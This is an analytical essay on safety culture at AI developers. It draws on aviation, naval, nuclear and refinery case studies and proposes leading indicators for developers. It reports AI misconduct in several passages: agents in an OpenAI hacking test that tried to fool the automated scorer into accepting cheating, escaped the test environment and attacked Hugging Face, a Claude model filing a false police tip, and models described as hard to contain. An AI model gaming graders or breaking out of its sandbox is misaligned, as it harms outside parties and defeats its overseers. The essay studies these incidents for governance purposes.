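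METR and Redwood's work is more independent but covers less. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the observation in late May. Nearly all the records they studied date from July 7 or later. The scope also excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how well OpenAI had investigated itself and whether its planned remedies would help, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team. The team took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

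METR acknowledged that it had good reason to keep working relationships with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It wrote that this had influenced some judgment calls in drafting and editing. NTSB investigators don't face the same pressure, because they don't depend on an invitation from a company like Uber. METR still stood by its conclusions and stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to them. OpenAI also invited the team back twice to give it more data than originally planned.

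Even with this limited access, METR reached a different explanation from OpenAI's. In July, OpenAI had written that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR concluded from about 1,300 transcripts that the agents already had a general way to produce the answers. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept their cheating. If outsiders could improve on the developer's first account of its models within a few weeks, they might also improve on its account of its staff. METR has since tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found gaps, and The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents.

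### Whether new capability explains the 2026 case

OpenAI's defenders could say no organization would have been ready for this. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorization. The agents found weaknesses unknown to both OpenAI and the software's makers, and combined their discoveries in a way no individual agent could have managed. OpenAI had tested the closed environment beforehand. When responders fixed one weakness on July 5, the agents found another within days. Hugging Face, a separate company with its own managers and security staff, was also unprepared.

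This explains a lot about how the agents got out but much less about why OpenAI took so long to notice, because detecting them did not require new technology. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight after the incident. But the agents generally weren't hiding from people. Greenblatt reports that they tried hard to fool the automated scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that many wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, but nobody was reading that reasoning.

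A similar delay followed an incident that required no special ability from the model. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on October 9, 2026, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One Claude model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Fortune* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable".

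The Uber case also suggests that technical surprise and organizational weakness can both contribute to the same accident. The car's failure to recognize a woman with a bicycle was a technical limitation, and the NTSB accepted that developers should expect such failures in an unfinished system. It faulted Uber for not having enough other protection when the failure came. OpenAI ran ExploitGym because it didn't know how good its models were at breaking into systems. A test of that kind needs safeguards that still work if the models turn out to be very good at it.

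The evidence does not, however, justify calling the cause "culture". There is no public testimony about deadlines, cost or fear of speaking up at OpenAI in those weeks, so we can learn little from the incident about production pressure. A shared assumption fits the known facts better. OpenAI wrote that its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". If people throughout the company believed that an agent in a closed test environment couldn't do much harm, that would explain why nobody extended the monitoring to these tests, why staff let the run continue on June 27 and why the tests resumed so quickly in July. That one mistaken belief would have weakened prevention, detection and response together, even if every team was careful by its own standards. This is an inference, because no one has published what those people believed.

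Hindsight may also make the June 27 decision look worse than it was. The on-call staff were dealing with agents assigned to attack software, so some alarming activity was normal. If they had seen hundreds of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, letting the run continue was an ordinary judgment, and stopping every such run would have made testing almost impossible. If this was one of very few, they were too quick to let the run continue despite a rare and serious sign. OpenAI could publish how many such alerts its staff received that spring and how many led them to stop a run.

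## Whether a strong safety culture can be enough

A single management team can also strengthen every safeguard at once, as Uber's did after the crash in Tempe. Suppose the developer in the worked example cut the time it spends in a degraded state from 10% to 1%. The chance that its four internal layers all fail together would drop from 0.0063 to about 0.0006, roughly the reduction it would get from adding a fully independent outside layer. If a strong safety culture could keep a company out of a degraded state that reliably, outside checks would matter much less. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether any organization can do this.

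### How an aircraft carrier avoids accidents

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that seemed bound to have disasters but rarely did. They chose US air traffic control, the power operations of a California utility and the Navy's aircraft carriers in peacetime, and called them high-reliability organizations.

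*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how aircraft land on an aircraft carrier. A cable stops each aircraft, and before it lands the crew must set four machines for its weight and speed. A wrong setting can tear off the aircraft's hook or let it roll into the sea. Up to a dozen people around the ship listen in as the crew repeat the settings, ready to react to anything unusual. By April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* had recorded 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, and had lost no aircraft to a setting error.

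The Navy also guarded against common causes of failure by having separate teams set the four machines in separate compartments. Only a mistake in the control tower could make all four wrong, and the tower had further independent checks. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations if they saw a danger, without asking a superior, and the Navy didn't punish sailors who turned out to be mistaken.

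Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned such observations into advice for managers. They recommend paying attention to small failures, distrusting simple explanations, watching daily operations closely, preparing to recover from surprises and deferring to whoever knows most. *Unsafe at any AUC* draws on this research because the findings suggest that an organization can sometimes stay safe with unreliable components if it actively manages their weaknesses. That would help AI developers, whose filters and monitors are unreliable. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is also optimistic about strong safety cultures, but it recommends that AI developers go beyond the best existing practice.

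Even on the carriers, cuts could increase risk. When the Navy shortened one ship's training by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw that the risks were higher. The *Enterprise* ran aground off San Diego, perhaps partly because it was taking part in an exercise that combined two normally separate ones. Roberts acknowledges in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the group studied only parts of larger organizations, so an excellent flight deck doesn't show that the rest of the ship was equally good. Similarly, an AI developer with an excellent security team could still have a poor testing team.

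### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a bleaker conclusion from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. His *Accidents, Normal* describes four failures, including one in a newly installed safety device, that the operators could easily have handled one at a time. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

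Perrow thinks such accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling leaves little slack or time to stop a failure from spreading. He calls the accidents "normal" because they come from the system itself, even when nobody has done anything seriously wrong.

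The Berkeley group's findings suggest that an organization can keep the formula's degraded time close to zero. But Perrow's theory implies that layers can fail together even in a healthy organization, because they affect each other. Suppose an unforeseen interaction defeats all four layers once in 1,000 occasions, whatever state the developer is in. Cutting the degraded time to 1% would then leave a joint failure rate of about 0.0016, and no improvement in culture could bring it below 0.001.

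Perrow also argues that tightly coupled systems need central control because there is no time for discussion, while complex ones need the people closest to the problem to decide. He doubts that one organization can do both. Roberts reports that the Berkeley organizations switched between the two, following the hierarchy in routine work and letting those with the most expertise decide in emergencies.

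The two sides disagree less about famous disasters than one might expect. Perrow doesn't count Challenger, Bhopal or Chernobyl as normal accidents, because he thinks large mistakes by designers, managers and workers caused them. By that standard, Macondo and the Uber crash were probably avoidable too. But Perrow doubts that organizations under production pressure will do what is needed to prevent such accidents.

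### Sagan's test with nuclear weapons

Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal. *Origens dos acidentes*, a set of lecture slides on the book from the Brazilian university UNESP, explains why this was a hard test for Perrow's theory. There had never been an accidental nuclear war or detonation, national leaders gave prevention a high priority, and the military could isolate, train and discipline its staff.

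In formerly classified archives, Sagan nevertheless found a series of close calls, some from the Cuban missile crisis. By Perrow's account of the book, production pressure, the interests of rival groups and "macho" values had taken priority over safety. Political manoeuvring and cover-ups had also limited what the military learned. Sagan predicted that a serious accident would happen in the long run unless the arsenal was radically changed.

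| | High-reliability school | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents | Good design and management can prevent them | They are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems |
| Safety as a goal | Leaders can put it first | It always competes with other goals |
| Backups | They make a system safer | They add complexity and can cause accidents |
| Learning | Organizations can learn from errors and simulations | Blame, underreporting and rewritten history get in the way |

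### Why cases rarely settle the dispute

Neither normal accident theory nor high reliability theory predicts how often accidents should happen, so almost any safety record fits both. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) ask whether a plane crash proves Perrow right or the long decline in crashes proves him wrong. They point out that the close calls Sagan documented could show either that the military was lucky or that its defences worked. More archival research can't resolve this, because every additional close call is also another disaster that something prevented.

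Both sides also chose their evidence in ways that favoured their conclusions. The Berkeley group picked organizations with good records and described their habits, without checking whether organizations with bad records had the same habits. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still works this way. Perrow admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity and tight coupling partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents.

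Leveson and colleagues think both sides overlook design. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. This loose coupling means that air traffic control isn't a counterexample to Perrow's theory, and it shows that engineers can often choose how much coupling a system has.

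The Hugging Face incident partly fits each theory. The agents combined weaknesses that nobody had foreseen, which is close to Perrow's interactive complexity. But the system wasn't tightly coupled, because weeks passed between the first warnings and the break-in. Some of the carriers' habits, such as taking small anomalies seriously and letting junior staff stop the work, might have helped in those weeks.

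### The conditions at AI developers

La Porte wrote that high-reliability organizations had nearly full technical knowledge of their operations and fairly stable processes. Leveson and colleagues noted in 2009 that air traffic control had barely changed in 30 years. AI developers have nothing like this stability. OpenAI documented GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra.

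Stability can't be essential, though, because carrier crews had to learn new procedures for jets and angled decks while at sea, without manuals. Rochlin and colleagues even thought that a lack of change makes organizations complacent. But the Navy had decades to adapt, and Roberts says all the organizations took many years to become as reliable as the researchers found them.

In peacetime, a carrier's captain can also cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences, but in war the carrier's own safety may no longer come first. A developer with rivals close behind is arguably more like a carrier at war. Rochlin and colleagues would probably object that there is a strong tension between safety and performance on carriers even in peacetime. But the Navy, unlike a developer, doesn't risk losing customers to a rival when it cancels a day of flights.

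People who have thought about how a developer could pause for safety also point out that idle researchers put pressure on managers to restart, and that anyone who disagrees with the pause can take their skills to a competitor, which a sailor can't do. A long pause would therefore need the support of the researchers as well as the chief executive. OpenAI's halts in 2026 lasted only weeks, so they didn't test this.

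The Navy also has the advantage of knowing how things fail. Rochlin and colleagues call its written procedures "the book of historical errors". Most safety cultures depend on such routines, because people stay careful by repeatedly practising against dangers they recognize. Many of the worst AI risks are rare or still in the future, and would mainly hurt people outside the company, so staff get little practice and little personal warning. Experts also disagree about which risks are real. High-reliability organizations are reluctant to learn by trial and error, "for fear that the first error will be the last trial", as Roberts puts it, but OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on learning that way.

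*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes how a company's safety scores can rise while its overall risk grows, because more capable models often score better on safety tests too. A team could therefore work conscientiously to improve those scores without making the company safer.

AI developers face only partial public scrutiny. Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (2011) explains that the original definition of a high reliability organization covered only those from which society demands failure-free operation. People notice a plane crash or a blackout at once, but they mostly can't see a skipped test at an AI developer. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip to the Philadelphia police. If outside demands help make high reliability organizations careful, an AI developer can't reproduce their culture just by copying their habits.

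A strong safety culture doesn't require long staff tenure. Nearly the whole crew of an aircraft carrier changes every 40 months, and about half of the officers leave each year. Experienced petty officers move between similar ships and pass on what they know, and the crew trains constantly. AI researchers also move between companies, but confidentiality rules limit what they can take with them. A developer with high turnover could still train its staff constantly and keep some experienced people whose main job is to teach.

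### Which habits a developer could copy

The sailor's power to halt flights is probably the easiest practice to copy. Leveson and colleagues argue that it works because a sailor can stop a landing but can't order one. Stopping is nearly always safe, and pausing a training run is similar, so there is a good precedent for OpenAI's rule that staff should pause after a severe alert unless they can show the alert is false.

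Stopping isn't always safe, however. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Similarly, switching off a released model could endanger companies that use it to defend their networks, and a junior employee might not know about that danger. Someone who knows how customers use the model would need to plan such a shutdown in advance.

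Weick and Sutcliffe's advice is also incomplete for a company under commercial pressure. *High reliability organizations* (2019) points out that their five principles leave out two things, a safety executive with real power outside the production and business departments and a high priority for safety among top managers. Without these, staff can notice every small failure and still be overruled on the launch date.

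### Does every accident reveal a bad culture?

Much of the evidence that culture causes accidents comes from investigators who already knew an accident had happened. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, can distort what they find. Perrow gives an example from a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia. Government inspectors declared the plant very safe shortly before a toxic gas leak there sent about 100 people to hospital. They returned after the leak, decided the plant had been an accident waiting to happen and fined the company.

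Culture is especially easy to blame in this way because it is loosely defined. La Porte himself called it a "slippery concept" in NASA's history volume. Boin and Schulman (2008), in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, note that the board investigating the loss of the shuttle Columbia used high-reliability organizations as its benchmark and found that NASA fell short. But according to Bourrier, the Berkeley group had never considered NASA one. Most companies would probably fall short of that benchmark too, including many that have never had a serious accident.

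Perrow objects that after an accident, investigators blame whatever conditions they find, and nobody examines the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of companies have a serious accident within ten years, and inquiries find a bad culture in 90% of those. If equally thorough inquiries would find a bad culture in 80% of the other companies, then learning that a company has one raises its estimated risk only from 5% to 5.6%. If they would find one in just 20% of the others, the estimated risk rises to about 19%. Accident reports provide the 90% figure but not the rate of bad culture among companies without accidents.

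The accident reports still have value. Thiokol's engineers objected before Challenger flew, and Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban before the crash, so hindsight didn't create that evidence. But hindsight may have influenced which documents investigators thought important, and companies without accidents may have similar documents in their files.

A fair comparison would need companies that face similar hazards, and researchers who judge each culture before they know which companies will have accidents. It would also need many accidents to show a reliable difference. Suppose researchers followed ten AI developers for ten years, and a serious accident had a 1% chance each year at each of the five with good cultures and a 3% chance at each of the five with bad ones. They would expect 0.5 accidents in the first group and 1.5 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to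 chance.

Researchers would therefore have to count smaller incidents, and a careful company may report more of these than a careless one. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage reporting. So researchers would need to find incidents themselves, for example by reading a sample of each developer's monitoring alerts.

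Bourrier similarly observed everyday work at four nuclear power plants, but without accident counts. Staff often adjusted the rules informally at some plants and rarely at others, and she attributed the difference to how the plants were organized. Researchers could observe everyday work at several AI developers in the same way, during launches and in quiet months. They would need the companies' permission and would have to avoid getting too close to their hosts, as Perrow accused the Berkeley group of doing.

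## Warning signs that safety culture is eroding

Investigators usually judge a company's safety culture after an accident. To detect problems sooner, a company needs signs that change before anything goes wrong, and it can easily choose the wrong ones, as BP did at its refinery in Texas City, Texas. An explosion there on March 23, 2005, five years before the Macondo blowout, killed 15 people and injured 180.

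### Good injury figures at Texas City

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes a restart in which workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a stack and formed a vapour cloud that ignited. BP had placed occupied trailers dangerously close to the unit.

At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP formed and funded an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Izundu, a journalist at the *Oil & Gas Journal*, quotes the panel's conclusion that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety. Personal safety covers falls, burns and vehicle accidents. Process safety means keeping dangerous chemicals inside the equipment, and it can get worse at a refinery even as personal injuries decline.

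In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery told the head of BP's refining business that the site's injury rate was its "best ever". Yet the number of leaks rose by 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked this figure but did not manage it. The refinery aimed to close 90% of the tasks that came out of process safety reviews, but the share it closed fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004.

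The refinery's process safety manager said the closure rate had fallen since 2003, when BP stopped counting it toward bonuses. Staff may have neglected the tasks once they were no longer rewarded for closing them. The 95% figure may also have been too high, since consultants later found that people at the site tended to tick boxes and then forget about the risk.

In late 2004 the same consultants surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 and found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts. On March 15, 2005, the site's business plan warned that the refinery would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". The explosion came six days later. BP's refining leadership had considered intervening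 further, but held off because injury rates had improved.

During the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of the level gauge in more than three-quarters of restarts. Operators did not report this, and the system that should have alerted managers was not fully working.

The Baker Panel found material deficiencies at all five of BP's US refineries, but the 2005 explosion happened at only one of them, Texas City. The warning signs were better evidence that the company was in trouble than of which plant would explode, or when.

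### What the chemical industry measures now

The UK's Health and Safety Executive concluded from accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland that injury rates don't measure the risk of a major accident. Its 2006 guide, HSG254, explains how companies can choose better measures. A company first lists the ways a major accident could happen and the controls that prevent each one. For every important control, it then chooses a leading indicator, which shows whether people are doing the work that keeps the control reliable, and a lagging indicator, which shows whether the control has failed.

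An organization can track whether checks on a safeguard are done and how often the safeguard fails. For a tank alarm, these measures could be the share of inspections finished on time and the number of alarms that failed when tested. For an AI developer's filter, they could be the share of planned attack tests completed and the number of harmful requests that got through. The two measures are more useful together. If the tests are on schedule but the filter keeps failing, the tests are probably the wrong ones. If the tests are late and nothing has got through, the developer may have been lucky, even though the failure count alone would look reassuring.

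In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published RP 754, a standard that sorts safety measurements into four tiers, from serious accidents down to routine work. Twenty years after the Texas City refinery explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed standards for process safety indicators among the industry's positive changes. An AI developer could build a similar set of indicators.

| Tier | What a refinery counts | What an AI developer could count |
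|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large leaks, or leaks with serious consequences | Serious harm outside the company, such as the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 2 | Smaller leaks | Minor harm outside the company, such as a false tip to the police |
| 3 | Close calls, such as pressure above the safe limit | Agents that get past one barrier before another stops them |
| 4 | Lapses in safety work, such as overdue inspections | Skipped tests, unread alerts, overdue fixes |

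A single plant has too few Tier 1 accidents to show a trend, but it may have hundreds of Tier 4 lapses. Tracking small events helps predict large ones only if they have the same causes. The injury rate at Texas City was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion because falls and explosions have mostly different causes. Likewise, a developer that counts its chatbot's rude answers learns little about whether its agents can escape from a test environment.

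The standard calls for companies to report accidents (Tiers 1 and 2) publicly, while early warning signs (Tiers 3 and 4) are mainly for internal use.

### How well culture surveys predict safety

Researchers have tested staff surveys more thoroughly than most other early signs. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) analysed 2,876 answers from 63 sites, covering 97% of US nuclear plants. Morrow and Barnes worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Koves for the industry's own safety body. They compared each plant's average answers with 11 measures of its performance, at the time of the survey and a year later. The measures included emergency reactor shutdowns, human errors, inspection findings and safety complaints to the regulator.

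Researchers who surveyed safety culture at 63 plants expected better culture to go along with fewer problems, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 in size. They found statistically significant correlations for several measures. With 63 plants, a correlation usually has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so a significant result means that the survey accounted for at least about 6% of the differences between plants on that measure. But about one of the 22 comparisons would be significant by chance even if the survey results were unrelated to the plants' problems.

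Earlier meta-analyses, which pool many studies, found similar figures in other industries. Morrow and colleagues report that correlations between safety culture and accidents or injuries in these analyses ranged from −0.22 to −0.39, which corresponds to 5% to 15% of the variation in accident rates. Correlations with safe behaviour were higher, at 0.43 to 0.61, but employees reported that behaviour themselves, and those who think well of the company may also think well of their own conduct.

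A correlation of −0.3 is fairly weak. If both measures follow a bell curve, then among 100 plants, about 30 of the 50 with the worst survey scores would also be among the 50 with the worst accident records, compared with 25 by chance. A regulator could sensibly use such a survey to decide which plants to inspect first, but not to conclude that a plant is safe.

*Safety Climate and Safety Outcomes* (2019), a meta-analysis of 120 samples with about 81,000 people, found that safety surveys written for a particular industry predicted safe behaviour and how people perceived risk better than general ones did. A questionnaire for AI developers should therefore probably ask about evaluations, launches and monitoring alerts instead of borrowing questions from other industries.

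Survey answers can also reflect past accidents, since people naturally think less of their company's safety after a bad one. Many older studies compared surveys with injuries that had already happened. In *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014) studied a multinational chemical manufacturer to find out how long survey results stay related to past and future incidents. A survey may not stay valid for long at AI developers, which can reorganize their safety teams twice in two years.

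### Why even a good sign correlates weakly

Accidents depend partly on chance, so even a perfect warning sign can predict them only to a limited degree. Suppose half of a group of plants average 0.5 accidents a year and the other half 1.5, and a perfect survey shows which plants are which. The correlation between the survey and one year's accidents is the standard deviation of the true rates divided by that of the accident counts. If accidents happen independently, that is 0.5 ÷ √(1 + 0.25), or about 0.45. If accidents are ten times rarer, the correlation falls to about 0.16. A low correlation with rare disasters is therefore weak evidence that a warning sign is useless.

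Real surveys also contain errors, and the plants that take part are often alike. US nuclear plants have the same regulator and similar procedures, so researchers are comparing fairly good plants with slightly better ones. Culture also affects accidents indirectly, through what people do. Morrow and colleagues cite a five-year study in which a group's safety climate predicted its members' motivation, and through it their behaviour. Behaviour, but not climate, predicted the next year's accidents.

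The small number of AI developers makes warning signs much harder to test. A study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations found correlations in the expected direction, but 13 cases were too few for them to be statistically significant. With nine AI developers, a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be significant, far above anything in the meta-analyses. Researchers would do better to follow one developer over many weeks and launches and check whether, for instance, overdue fixes tend to increase before close calls.

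*I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* found that managers almost always view safety culture more positively than the people who do the work, so an average survey score that includes many managers will look too good. The gap between the two groups may be a better warning sign than the average, since a growing gap suggests that bad news isn't reaching managers.

### Candidate indicators for AI developers

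No AI developer publishes a set of leading indicators like those in the refineries' lower tiers, but most of the data needed to compile one already exists in companies' ordinary business records.

| Indicator | What it measures | Where the data are | False alarms | How a developer could game it | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test days per release | Time testers have with the final model | Release schedules | Faster tests, or a minor update | Count days spent on earlier versions | No, apart from leaks |
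| Waivers and threshold edits | How often the developer excuses itself from a rule or moves a limit | Approval records and framework change logs | Correcting a badly drawn threshold | Reinterpret the rule instead of waiving it | Edits yes, waivers no |
| Direction of framework changes | Whether new versions loosen or tighten the costliest promises | Published versions | Dropping a rule that never worked | Surround one big loosening with many small improvements | Yes |
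| Safety share of computing power | The priority of safety work when chips are short | Internal usage accounts | Total computing power grew faster than safety work needed | Relabel product work as safety work | No |
| Overdue fixes | Whether known gaps stay open | Repair trackers | A thorough review added many tasks at once | Extend deadlines, or close tasks without fixing anything | No |
| Time from alert to decision | Whether staff can act on a warning | Monitoring and on-call logs | A difficult case needed more time | Classify fewer alerts as serious | Only if the developer publishes a timeline |
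| Late safety reports | Whether launches get ahead of the safety work | Release and publication dates | Extra tests delayed the report | Publish a thin report on time | Yes |
| Departures | Whether safety staff are giving up on the company | Personnel records and public statements | Better offers, or the end of a project | Rename jobs, or restrict what leavers may say | Partly |
| Staff dissent | Whether people close to the work are worried | Surveys and internal complaints | An open company hears more complaints | Discourage complaints, so that the count falls | Partly, through the press and open letters |

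Outsiders can fully see only two of these signs, the direction of framework changes and late safety reports, and the developer controls both the framework and the reports. Overdue fixes and the time from alert to decision are probably the most informative signs, because an auditor could check the dates against a sample of the original records. Auditors may soon be able to ask for this information. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

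Any of these measures can change the behaviour it is meant to record. At the workshop described by the National Academies, the psychologist Tara Behrend mentioned surgical trainees who performed unnaturally because they feared a training system would record their mistakes. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping the indicators out of bonuses, but Texas City's closure rate shows that managers may then ignore them. Counting something harder to fake would help. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies document safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them up through a channel separate from the managers who want to ship. An auditor could then count the unanswered objections and read the answers.

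Several indicators together can give a much stronger warning than one. The developer in the worked example is degraded 10% of the time. If each indicator gives a warning in 60% of degraded periods and 20% of healthy ones, one warning raises the chance that the developer is degraded from 10% to 25%. Three raise it to 75%, provided that the indicators go off independently within each state. But warnings, like safeguards, can have a common cause. If the three always go off together, perhaps because a big launch disturbs all of them, they are no stronger evidence than one.

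A missing update can also be a warning sign. If a developer's safety staff are too busy to update the tracker, the last figure will continue to look fine until someone replaces it.

### Three indicators in the public record

Outsiders can only roughly estimate how many days a developer spends testing each model. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* counted more than 20 model updates from OpenAI in the year to February 2026, or about one every 18 days. Each update didn't necessarily get 18 days of testing, since teams can test several models in parallel and many updates are small. But this pace makes it easier to believe the *Financial Times* report that testers had days where they once had months.

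The time from alert to decision seems to have fallen at OpenAI. In July 2026 staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, and in September they took about two and a half hours to stop a job. Two incidents are too few to show a trend, especially since the first involved many agents and the second involved one. Neither figure includes the more damaging delay after the warnings of May and June.

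The clearest evidence comes from whether changes to safety frameworks strengthen or weaken them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached dangerous limits. These companies had also published fuller frameworks, so anyone who counted pages or new provisions would see progress.

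This looks like erosion of the most expensive safeguard, but it doesn't prove that safety culture got worse inside each company. Four companies that make the same change at about the same time are probably responding to the same outside pressure, and some of them gave rivals' behaviour as the reason. The cause matters less to the public, because a pause rule that depends on what rivals do may fail at every developer at once.

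### What the AI Safety Index can detect

The Index is the broadest regular attempt to judge developers from outside. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts on AI research and governance graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They looked at 37 indicators, using questionnaire answers and public evidence collected up to June 3. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which is preparation for extreme risks from future systems.

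The trend in scores depends on the earlier edition used for comparison. Compared with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July, scores had risen at six of the seven companies that appear in both editions, though Anthropic's rose only from 2.64 to 2.66. Compared with the winter 2025 edition, four companies had lower grades, one had a higher grade and three were unchanged. The institute added indicators and changed the panel slightly between editions, so small changes mean little.

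The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that publishes little. It also warns that a focus on documented practices may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company returned the questionnaire, which four did not. Another is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A developer could have good reasons for refusing to endorse it and still test its models carefully.

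The Index's summer edition ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. In the month the edition was published, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of those evaluations and attacked Hugging Face. The Index had measured whether OpenAI ran many tests, but only OpenAI had information on whether anyone was watching the agents during the tests and what staff did with the warnings. The incident alone can't show that the ranking was wrong, but an outside index of this kind could hardly have predicted it.

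### What staff told Axios

On November 24, 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the unreleased models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

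Mills reports two different worries. Fear of the models could come from a healthy safety culture whose technology has become more dangerous. Employees who think their executives are out of touch with the risks, or will choose profits over safety, are describing the company itself. The second worry resembles the one at Texas City, where workers doubted that managers were concerned about the right dangers.

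The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group that often criticizes the nuclear industry, reports that a climate that discouraged workers from speaking up led to severe safety problems at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut and at Davis-Besse in Ohio. The US nuclear regulator also counts the complaints it receives from plant staff. Morrow and colleagues explain that a sharp increase can mean that staff have lost confidence in the plant's own process for raising concerns or no longer feel safe using it. Employees of an AI developer who take their concerns to a reporter may be doing so for the same reasons.

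Still, the article can't show how common these concerns are inside the two companies. Two dozen people are a tiny share of the two workforces, some of the sources were outside the companies, and reporters tend to hear from those who are most worried. The article also can't show whether concern is growing, because nobody asked the same question a year earlier. The sources' anonymity proves little, since confidentiality rules would explain it even at a company that welcomes criticism.

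In response, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The delay is more useful evidence than the promise because an auditor could check its dates.

Measuring safety culture properly would not be difficult. An outside body could give all staff the same anonymous survey twice a year and publish the results for managers and non-managers separately. Consultants at Texas City surveyed more than a thousand people this way, and managers had their report two months before the explosion.

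### Why departures alone are ambiguous

Departures attract a lot of attention because they are more visible than any survey. Tech Brew reported that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026. Their reasons had little in common. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic with a letter about "pressures to set aside what matters most" and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT. Two co-founders left xAI on apparently friendly terms, though Elon Musk suggested that he had pushed them out.

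The same week, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January for alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. Outsiders can't tell whether her dismissal was a sign of eroding safety culture, ordinary discipline or both.

Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff and 15% of them leave in a normal year. By chance, the number of departures would usually fall between 8 and 22. If a worsening culture raised the rate to 20%, about 20 people would leave, which is still within that range. Developers don't publish the size of their safety teams or their normal turnover, so outsiders usually have only a list of people who left.

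Departures can also be a misleading measure of safety culture. They may fall while the culture continues to get worse, because the most worried people have already gone. Employees waiting to sell shares may stay despite their doubts, and then many may leave at once for reasons unrelated to safety. Someone who leaves for a regulator or an outside testing group may even make the industry safer.

Departures of safety staff are more informative when a developer compares them with turnover among its other researchers, which would cancel out much of the effect of pay and share sales. Several people leaving one team soon after a single decision is a stronger warning sign than the same number leaving over a year. What departing staff say also matters, especially when it is specific enough to check. For example, David Robinson complained that the people writing OpenAI's safety reports were too rushed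 to consider big changes, a claim that could be checked against launch dates, staff numbers and working hours.

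## What makes an outside check independent

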